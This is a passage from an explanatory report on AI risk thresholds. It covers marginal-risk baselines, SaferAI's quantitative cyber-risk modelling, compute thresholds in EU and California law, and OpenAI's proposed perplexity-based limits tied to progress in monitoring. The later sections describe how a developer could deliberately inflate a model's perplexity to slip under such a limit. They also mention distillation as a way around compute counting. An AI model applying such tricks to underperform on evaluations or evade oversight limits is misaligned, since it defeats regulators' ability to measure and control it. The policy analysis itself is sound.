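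The case for the moving baseline is that refusing to release a model prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help from a competitor. That is often true of a single release. But if every company reasons this way, total risk can keep rising without any of them exceeding its threshold. The problem gets worse if companies also include in the baseline models they expect competitors to release, because each could then justify its own risk by pointing to risks that others have not yet taken.

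Several companies' frameworks included this kind of reasoning when Stelling and colleagues scored them. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released a similarly dangerous model without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. Meta committed to stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios.

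Governments use marginal risk too. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption is easy to defend, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But one company's decision to publish a powerful model can then reduce other companies' security commitments under the code.

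A fixed baseline also has a drawback. In the example, the third company and all later ones are refused, although their models add no more risk than each of the first two. A regulator could deal with this by capping the total risk and giving each company a share, much as aviation regulators divide an aircraft's allowed risk among its possible failures. No company could do this alone, because it has no authority over its competitors.

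### Whether benefits should count

A model that speeds up medical research could save lives, which is a reason to tolerate more risk from it than from a model with no such use. Koessler and colleagues argue for considering benefits when setting a threshold, which they distinguish from applying it later. Letting benefits excuse a model that has already exceeded the threshold would defeat the threshold's purpose.

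Measuring the benefits is difficult. Shipping regulators use a ratio of benefit to deaths, borrowed from aviation, and estimate the benefit from company revenue. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery that other people can use for free. It would also count income from uses that do society little good.

Even with perfect measurements, two reasonable methods can give opposite answers about whether a risk is tolerable. A hypothetical model might save 1,000 lives a year but carry a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The average loss is 100 lives a year, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the model by ten to one. The UK's point for industrial accidents, if extended to a million deaths, would permit such a disaster only once in 100 million years, and the model would exceed that limit by a factor of 10,000. The UK guidance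 was never meant for disasters of this size, but the example shows that choosing between average harm and the worst case can matter more than any refinement of the estimates.

### Who may set the level

Under both the EU code and California's SB 53, the company that profits from a model also decides how much risk from it is acceptable. Nuclear power has precedents for this, in Sweden and under the NRC's new licensing rule. But a nuclear operator needs a licence before it can run a reactor, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to obtain one before releasing a model.

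Those who would leave the choice to developers usually argue that developers understand the technology best and that it changes too quickly for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 in these terms. The law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. It has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

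Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them build the link model, which is a scientific task. It gives them no special authority to set the tolerable level of risk, because someone can know how an AI model works without knowing how many deaths other people should accept. Checks on a company's claims can show that the company broke its own framework, but a company could follow its framework perfectly while openly tolerating a very high risk.

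Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally set risk thresholds, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. A regulator's authority is also limited, because a model released in California can harm people in countries that had no part in the decision. Until regulators act, companies could at least ask outsiders what level of risk they would accept, but almost all of the 12 frameworks scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on this.

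## Deriving a capability threshold from a level of risk

None of the 12 companies had shown that a capability threshold keeps risk below a stated level. To show this, a developer needs a link model that relates AI capabilities to harm. In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for building one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

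### SaferAI's six steps

The method estimates the damage that one type of attack causes in an average year:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

It has six steps:

1. Choose the attack scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into parameters that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each parameter for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
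4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on standard tests (benchmarks).
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change if attackers had an AI model of a given capability.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a probability distribution for the damage.

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. SaferAI's example categories give 560 combinations, so the researchers removed implausible combinations and near-duplicates, and favoured attacks that are already common. They chose nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who redirect company invoices to state spies who steal weapon designs.

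To estimate the chance of success, they divide an attack into stages, such as breaking into a network or gaining administrator rights, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They keep only the stages whose failure would stop the attack, estimate the chance of passing each one given success at the stage before, and multiply these chances, as engineers do along a branch of an event tree. Modest help at every stage can therefore have a large combined effect. In an invented attack with five stages, each with a 55% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 5% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 68.5%, it succeeds about 15% of the time.

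The baseline figures come from police, government and security-company data, and a cybersecurity expert reviews each set. To test this review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and shows only that he could spot planted errors.

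The researchers chose two benchmarks to measure capability. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported for a reward. The experts imagine a model that reliably solves every task up to a certain difficulty and usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate each parameter for criminals with full access to that model, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. After a group discussion, they estimate everything again.

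The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times. All the values in a draw come from the same expert because a person who overestimates one parameter may overestimate the others too.

### What the cyber study found

Expert elicitation, the collection of structured probability judgements, was the bottleneck. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. With ten parameters and five difficulty levels, this scenario alone required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed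 to play five different cybersecurity experts.

The simulations suggested that the best AI available in autumn 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for amateurs who use fraudulent emails to redirect invoices. A model able to solve all the benchmark tasks would raise the risk further. In some scenarios AI increased the damage mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

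The nine human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities, perhaps partly because only probabilities have an upper limit. Their disagreement about those three quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. Some of it was about how crime works, which a better hacking benchmark wouldn't settle. Several experts argued that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware gang isn't technical, pointing out that one gang, LockBit, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code.

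The experts' stated uncertainty was also unreliable. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should normally give a wide range. Murray and colleagues found correlations of 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of that expert's estimates from the group average. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline for the same parameter, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

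The researchers could compare the simulated experts with human ones only in the ransomware scenario. There, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases less than a tenth of what the human experts expected. The results for the other eight scenarios rely on the simulated experts, so they may also be much lower than human experts' estimates would be.

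In the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce risk, the reduction may partly reflect the shape of the estimates. The simulated experts predicted that existing AI tools might hinder highly skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In an invented example, suppose the baseline gives a 90% chance that an attack costs $1 million and a 10% chance that it costs $21 million, for an average of $3 million. If an estimator replaces this with a range from $1 million to $2 million, the average falls by half, even though the most likely cost has risen.

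Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and suggest using them to compare risks instead. Even the comparisons need care, because the narrow ranges affected some scenarios more than others.

### Working backwards from tolerated damage

SaferAI's researchers say a regulator could use such models to set thresholds by dividing an overall limit among scenarios and working out which safeguards would keep each scenario within its share. They don't do this calculation, but an invented example shows how it would work.

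Suppose 20 groups each attempt an attack 10 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is 20 × 10 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million a year. Suppose also that a regulator will tolerate an extra $400 million a year from all AI-assisted cyberattacks, and analysts think this scenario accounts for a tenth of the total. The scenario's share of the increase is $40 million, so its expected damage can rise to $60 million a year before reaching the limit. If AI affects only the chance of success, that chance can triple to 15%. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, the chance of success can rise only to 7.5%, or 1.5 times the baseline.

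The success rate without AI is also uncertain, because criminals don't report their failed attempts. The table shows how the limit changes for rates between 2% and 12%.

| Success without AI | Damage without AI | Highest permitted success, attempts unchanged | Permitted multiple | Highest permitted success, attempts doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8 million | 12% | 6 | 6% |
| 5% | $20 million | 15% | 3 | 7.5% |
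| 12% | $48 million | 22% | 1.8 | 11% |

In the bottom row, doubling the number of attempts would exceed the limit even if AI did not raise the chance of success, because the highest chance the limit allows is 11%, which is below the baseline of 12%.

The permitted multiple ranges from 6 to 1.8, but if the number of attempts stays the same, the permitted rise is 10 percentage points in every row. The baseline cancels out because the extra damage depends on how many additional attacks succeed. A developer who is unsure of the baseline should therefore state the limit in percentage points. That limit still depends on the number of attempts and the damage per attack, which the experts found harder to estimate.

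The regulator must then convert the permitted success rate into a level of capability. Suppose three experts estimate the chance of success for models that can solve benchmark tasks up to each of five levels of difficulty (these figures are also invented).

| Hardest level the model can solve | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 9% | 18% |
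| 4 | 8% | 16% | 35% |
| 5 | 12% | 30% | 60% |

With a limit of 15%, the capability threshold is level 4 by expert B's estimate and level 3 by expert C's, while expert A's estimate would allow even the most capable model. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, the limit is 7.5% and the threshold is level 4 for expert A, level 3 for B and level 2 for C. The regulator could use the average of the three estimates, which gives level 4 under the 15% limit and level 3 under the 7.5% limit, or use the most cautious estimate. As with the air-to-blood ratio for lead, the choice of estimate can matter as much as the choice of tolerable harm.

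Real models also don't always solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the researchers knew of came from OpenAI's o3, which had found five of the flaws. In SaferAI's difficulty ranking of 47 tasks, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so they treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. Adding ranks is a rough convention, and the experts' estimates may not apply to a model with such an uneven record.

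Safeguards can also change the threshold. The cyber study assumes that every attacker can use the model's full abilities, because people still find ways around developers' restrictions. If safeguards kept 15 of the 20 invented groups from using the model at all, those groups would still cause $15 million of damage. The other five could then succeed 45% of the time before the total reached $60 million. A company could therefore release a much more capable model, but it would have to show that the safeguards kept out three-quarters of the attackers.

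### Anthropic's uplift bands and thresholds without a derivation

The clearest example from a developer is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with that model in May 2025. Anthropic compared how well two groups planned a task related to biological weapons, one with the model's help and one with only ordinary internet resources. It used a risk model to set two levels of uplift, expressed as multiples of the unaided group's performance. It considered the added risk acceptable below the lower level and significant above the higher one. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

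This goes further than describing a dangerous ability in words, because a trial result can be compared with a level derived from risk. However, a multiple depends on the baseline. Rises from 10% to 30% and from 40% to 60% are both gains of 20 percentage points, but the first is a threefold uplift and the second only 1.5-fold.

Most published thresholds have no such calculation behind them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the cyber thresholds in companies' safety frameworks in their University of California, Berkeley report, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They found that the thresholds typically weren't based on specific threat models. Microsoft's threshold, for example, depended on whether a model gave "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low to medium skill. Meta started from outcomes, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate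 network, and listed the abilities that would make them possible. This is closer to a link model, but it lacks numbers.

A threshold can also contain a number without being derived from risk. Magic, an AI coding company, set one of its thresholds at a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find previously unknown software flaws or break into critical infrastructure. A tenfold reduction in cost could add $1 million or $1 billion of damage, depending on how many such experts there are and what currently limits them. If the main limit is fear of arrest, making attacks cheaper may add little damage.

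Anthropic's 2025 policy used a twofold acceleration as a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if progress in a single year matched two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. The pace of research is worth watching because AI could improve faster than people can develop safeguards. But nobody has shown that the risk becomes intolerable at twice the historical pace rather than at 1.5 or 3 times. The threshold is therefore more useful as a trigger for closer scrutiny than as an estimate of the point where the risk becomes intolerable.

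### Combining more kinds of evidence

The Berkeley report proposes setting thresholds with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram that assigns probabilities to uncertain quantities and uses arrows to show which ones directly affect others. Given new evidence about one quantity, the network updates the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose analysts see a 20% chance that a new model makes fraudulent emails much more effective. They expect a team of testers to succeed in a realistic exercise 80% of the time if it does, and 30% of the time if it doesn't. When the testers succeed, the probability rises to:

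(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%

Reports of real fraud then arrive, and such reports are three times more likely if the model is dangerous than if it is not. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability that the model is dangerous rises again, to 67%. All these numbers are invented. The 67% would be too high if the testers had copied their methods from the same fraud cases, but an extra arrow in the network could account for the overlap.

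SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network in its sixth step, so the two approaches differ mainly in what goes into the network and how people use it. SaferAI ties each parameter to one benchmark and asks experts for a fixed mapping from scores to risk. Its simplified network can estimate the chance that a whole attack will succeed, but it can't use evidence about one stage to revise the probability of another. Jackson and colleagues want to combine benchmarks with evidence from real attacks and from testers' attempts to misuse a model, and to keep updating the estimates. They use the example of phishing, in which fraudsters trick people into revealing passwords or other information. They don't propose a definitive threshold.

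Using more evidence is sensible, because a score on hacking puzzles is little guide to how well a model negotiates a ransom. But it requires more estimates. For a yes-or-no quantity with five yes-or-no causes, analysts must estimate 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, unless they make simplifying assumptions. SaferAI struggled to find experts for a much simpler network.

### Asking about the total instead of the steps

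In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's post summarising its work, a critic suggested skipping most of the risk model. He thought it would be more accurate to describe an AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask them directly how much damage to expect.

The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that each may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. They cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but conceded that combining the parts might lose the accuracy gained. The critic answered that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that a model chosen by the organisers hides this disagreement.

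*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) used something close to the direct method. It surveyed experts about worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, and asked what would happen if a particular AI capability became widely available. Under that assumption, the chance that the experts gave to a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, going by the median answer. Their median estimate of expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would best reduce the risk.

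The critic is right that agreement on the steps doesn't validate the total. The survey also shows that a company can link one capability to harm without modelling every stage of an attack. The detailed model is more useful for finding which stage AI helps with most and where a safeguard would prevent the most damage. SaferAI's researchers would like to ask experts both kinds of question and compare the answers, but say they have lacked the time and the money to pay them.

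### Errors that more simulation cannot remove

Running more simulations can't correct a wrong estimate of a scenario's share of the total risk. If the invented ransomware attacks account for 5% of AI-assisted damage instead of 10%, their share of the tolerated damage falls to $20 million, and the permitted success rate falls from 15% to 10%. SaferAI's selection also favours attacks with a long history, but AI might make new ones possible. The researchers argue that new types will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is plausible for ordinary crime but less reassuring for rare catastrophes, which may have no history.

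Attackers and defenders will also react. SaferAI treats the number of attempts as independent of the chance of success, but criminals are likely to attack more often when attacks pay better. Suppose there is an equal chance that each of the 20 groups makes 10 attempts with a 5% success rate or 30 attempts with a 15% success rate. The expected damage is $100 million, but multiplying the average number of attempts (20) by the average success rate (10%), as if they were independent, would give only $80 million. Defenders can reduce the damage by fixing flaws and spending more on security as losses grow, and they can use AI too. SaferAI left these responses out because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. The critic considered such reactions crucial because any one of them could change the total greatly, and the researchers agreed that using a static model was probably their biggest drawback.

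The experts' errors may also be correlated, because they read the same reports and know the same past attacks. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Averaging the estimates of nine experts reduces the error by two-thirds if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, the reduction is only about a quarter, and the nine experts are less informative than two independent ones. Shared errors can also come from the tests. If testers fail to draw out a model's best performance, they underestimate its capability in every scenario, and Murray and colleagues expect that this problem could outweigh all the others.

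The method is also weak on very large losses, because the experts give a range for the average damage per attack, and people find it hard to include rare disasters in an average. If one successful attack in 1,000 costs $2 billion, it adds $2 million to the average, which would double it in the invented example. The researchers recommend modelling such losses separately.

The best check would be to compare predictions with what happens, but SaferAI has little evidence of this kind so far. It has mostly compared one set of estimates with another, and both could be wrong in the same way. Others could test a prediction from one of its ransomware models. Once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang should carry out many more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data, enough for security companies to notice. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to AI, because AI models, criminals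 and defences all change at once. The researchers therefore also hope to publish predictions before controlled trials that compare people working with and without AI.

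## Training compute and perplexity as stand-ins for capability

A developer can test a model's hacking ability only after building the model, and the result depends partly on the testers' skill. Legislators have therefore often relied on the amount of computation used in training, which is less directly tied to harm but easier to establish. Developers can forecast it before training begins, and two engineers with the same records should get similar answers. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed international inspections above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and suggested that tracking compute and energy use might make the inspections workable. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as another stand-in for capability.

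Training compute is easier to measure than dangerous capability, but it is less closely connected to harm. EPA published the two numbers that connect lead in the air to lost IQ points, but nobody has published equivalent numbers for training compute. A small model trained on virus research could be dangerous at a fraction of the compute threshold, while a huge model that only makes videos could exceed it and be of little use to a terrorist. If crossing the threshold only leads to paperwork and closer testing, flagging the video model does little harm. Missing the virus model is more serious because nobody may examine it at all.

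### Counting the operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and a program corrects the parameters to improve the predictions. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations during the prediction and four during the correction, which gives the usual estimate:

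training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took 6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³, or about 3.8×10²⁵, operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but well below California's 10²⁶. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and estimates for those models should count only the active parameters. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 50 billion at a time, counting them all would overstate its compute 20-fold.

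An analyst can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). Each chip can do up to 3.12×10¹⁴ operations a second, so in 95 days they could have done 6.4×10²⁵ operations. But chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At a third of full speed, the total is about 2.1×10²⁵ operations, with a range from 1.9×10²⁵ at 30% to 2.6×10²⁵ at 40%.

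The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method and allow an error of 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* and Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. If a company estimates 9×10²⁴ operations, the true figure could be as high as 1.17×10²⁵, which is over the threshold. To rule this out, the company would need a guard band, treating any estimate above about 7.7×10²⁴ as over the threshold. Companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of expecting that it will.

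The Commission also had to decide how to treat models built from other models. The compute counted for a compressed version of a model, or for a smaller one trained to imitate it, includes the compute of the original, as DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Otherwise, a company could train a very large model, transfer most of its ability to a small one and report only the small one's compute. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A third of Llama 3.1's compute is about 1.3×10²⁵ operations, so under this test a company could use 10²⁵ operations to modify it without taking on those duties, even though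 training a new model with that much compute would reach the EU's threshold.

### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

The thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ training operations were reasonable ways to pick out the largest models of the day, but neither came from a published calculation of harm. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number, first in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed and then in SB 53. EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the best-known model likely to exceed it.

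A lower EU threshold determines which models count as general-purpose, and it rose tenfold within months. The Commission's working paper suggested 10²² operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), but the final guidelines use 10²³, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Act's recitals associate general-purpose ability with models of at least a billion parameters. Either threshold is consistent with that, because by the formula above a billion-parameter model would reach 10²² operations with about 1.7 trillion training tokens and 10²³ with about 17 trillion.

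### How compute and capability drift apart

A 30% error in counting training operations matters much less than changes in how much capability those operations produce. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that pace continued, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2023 would take about 4×10²³ three years later, or about 23 times fewer (plausible range about 6 to 150).

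OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls about 40-fold a year. This figure doesn't measure progress in training alone, because cheaper chips and cheaper ways of running a model also lower the cost, but it is consistent with such progress.

Individual models show the drift too. Before GPT-5, each numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times the pretraining compute of its predecessor. GPT-5, released in 2025, would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern, but Transformer reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI that it used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Similarly, in 2024 Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the company's largest earlier model on several tests. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a claim by analysts at SemiAnalysis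 that Anthropic had also trained a larger model, kept it private and used it to generate training material for Sonnet. If so, the compute used in Sonnet's own training run would understate the total compute behind its abilities.

Much of the recent improvement in capability has come after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach the model to reason through a problem before replying. SB 53 includes the compute for this later training, but no training threshold includes the reasoning a model does in use. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2×10¹¹ operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ operations, and a million tokens of reasoning take 2,000 times as many. The training compute is the same in both cases, although the model may solve a problem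 with the longer reasoning that it can't solve with the short answer.

Training compute still helps indicate how capable the leading developers' models are. Transformer attributes the pause in scaling to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models, and reports that Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. So the largest training runs will probably continue to produce many of the most capable models. But the compute threshold catches a steadily smaller share of the models above a fixed level of ability.

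The EU's AI Act allows for this drift in *Article 51*, which requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text of July 27, 2026. It is less clear whether it should rise or fall, because different aims require opposite changes. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold as those models grow. But if the aim is to catch any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because reaching that ability takes less compute every year.

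Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of parameters, its training data and the kinds of input it accepts, as Prighter's *Annex XIII* sets out. This is a sensible safeguard, but the Commission has to notice the model first, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the Commission as under-resourced for the work.

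### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures the result of pretraining instead of the resources that went into it, so a better algorithm improves the score even if compute stays the same. A tester gives the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

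Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −2.30, and the log-perplexity is the negative of their average, about 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of zero.

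On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The typical probability in the table is e^(−score), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
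|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | 45% or more | "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | unknown |

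Pachocki argues that ordinary benchmarks soon become too easy, but that progress in prediction should remain informative. He also fears that AI will speed up pretraining research as suddenly as it sped up mathematics, perhaps as soon as 2027, and that methods for monitoring models won't keep up. A prediction score would show such a jump whether people or AI systems had made the discoveries.

He therefore proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects new abilities to emerge in the window of 0.68 to 0.7, but he did not propose stopping there or choose any other limit. Reuters found that he also did not specify the milestone, how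 to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations. They propose thresholds but don't give numbers for them either. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one, and the criteria for the first would focus on how well people can monitor the model.

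### Making scores comparable

Developers split text into tokens differently, which changes their models' perplexity scores even when the models predict the text equally well. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit.

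In an invented example, two models predict a text of 1,000 bytes, and for each the logarithms add up to −200. One developer divides the text into 250 tokens and reports 0.80. The other divides it into 300 and reports 0.67, which is already below the window where Pachocki expects new abilities. Several OpenAI employees replied to Manheim's objection that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens was easy. They were right about the adjustment. Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens gives bits per byte:

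bits per byte = 200 ÷ (0.693 × 1,000) ≈ 0.29

Both models get the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that developers might need this measure. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Suleyman also reported a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test data. That score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft had permission to use the data and uses the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

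Differences in training data are harder to correct. A model trained on code resembling OpenAI's will predict that code better, even if it is no more capable at anything else. Pachocki acknowledges a similar problem within OpenAI, where GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained on the right kind of data for their scores on code to reflect their general ability. A broader set of test texts would help, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give to code, biology papers and novels, and each choice would favour some developers. Mowshowitz thinks that comparing successive models from one company would be enough to start with. That would help outsiders see progress accelerating, but setting a common limit requires scores that are comparable between companies.

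### Abilities gained after pretraining

Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that Pachocki's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. A perplexity limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed almost all of that progress.

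The best defence of a perplexity limit is that pretraining creates latent abilities and later training only draws them out, so the limit restricts how much there is to draw out. But the same score was evidently compatible with a very wide range of ability, and nobody in 2023 could have predicted GPT-5.2's abilities from GPT-4's score. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may now track progress more closely than it did then. OpenAI's phrase "other measurements" allows for measuring what perplexity misses, but the limit would have to rely mostly on those measurements whenever progress shifts back to later training.

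Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, argued for capping compute instead of limiting individual models. Under a limit on models, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, so capability could jump as soon as someone ignored the limit or stole the methods. Manheim agreed that limiting pretraining alone is not enough, but preferred to stop all training until developers agree on rules.

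### Gaming and verification

Developers have always tried to lower perplexity, so they have had no reason to make a model look worse than it is. A limit on perplexity would give them one. Stein-Perlman expects that a company could easily raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the company cares about.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a developer changes a model so that it always gives a 10% probability to a meaningless token that never appears in the test, and reduces every other probability by a tenth. The log-perplexity rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so a model that scored 0.69 would now score almost 0.80. The model would still rank the real tokens in the same order, and the developer could recover the original by deleting the meaningless token. An inspector with full access would spot this trick but might miss a subtler one. Manheim replied that perplexity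 is still harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy.

Keeping the test data secret would make sabotage harder but also stop outsiders from checking the results. OpenAI's scores come from internal code, and third parties cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that there is little test data and that the company may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft's result shows that a second company can run the test, but it doesn't confirm the scores OpenAI reported for its own models. An independent body could go further by holding unpublished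 text and running every developer's models on it.

### What the curve cannot predict

Even perfectly measured scores would not show which abilities come next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki likewise says it was not clear beforehand that new mathematical and cyber abilities would appear below 0.8, and that he does not know what to expect at 0.7.

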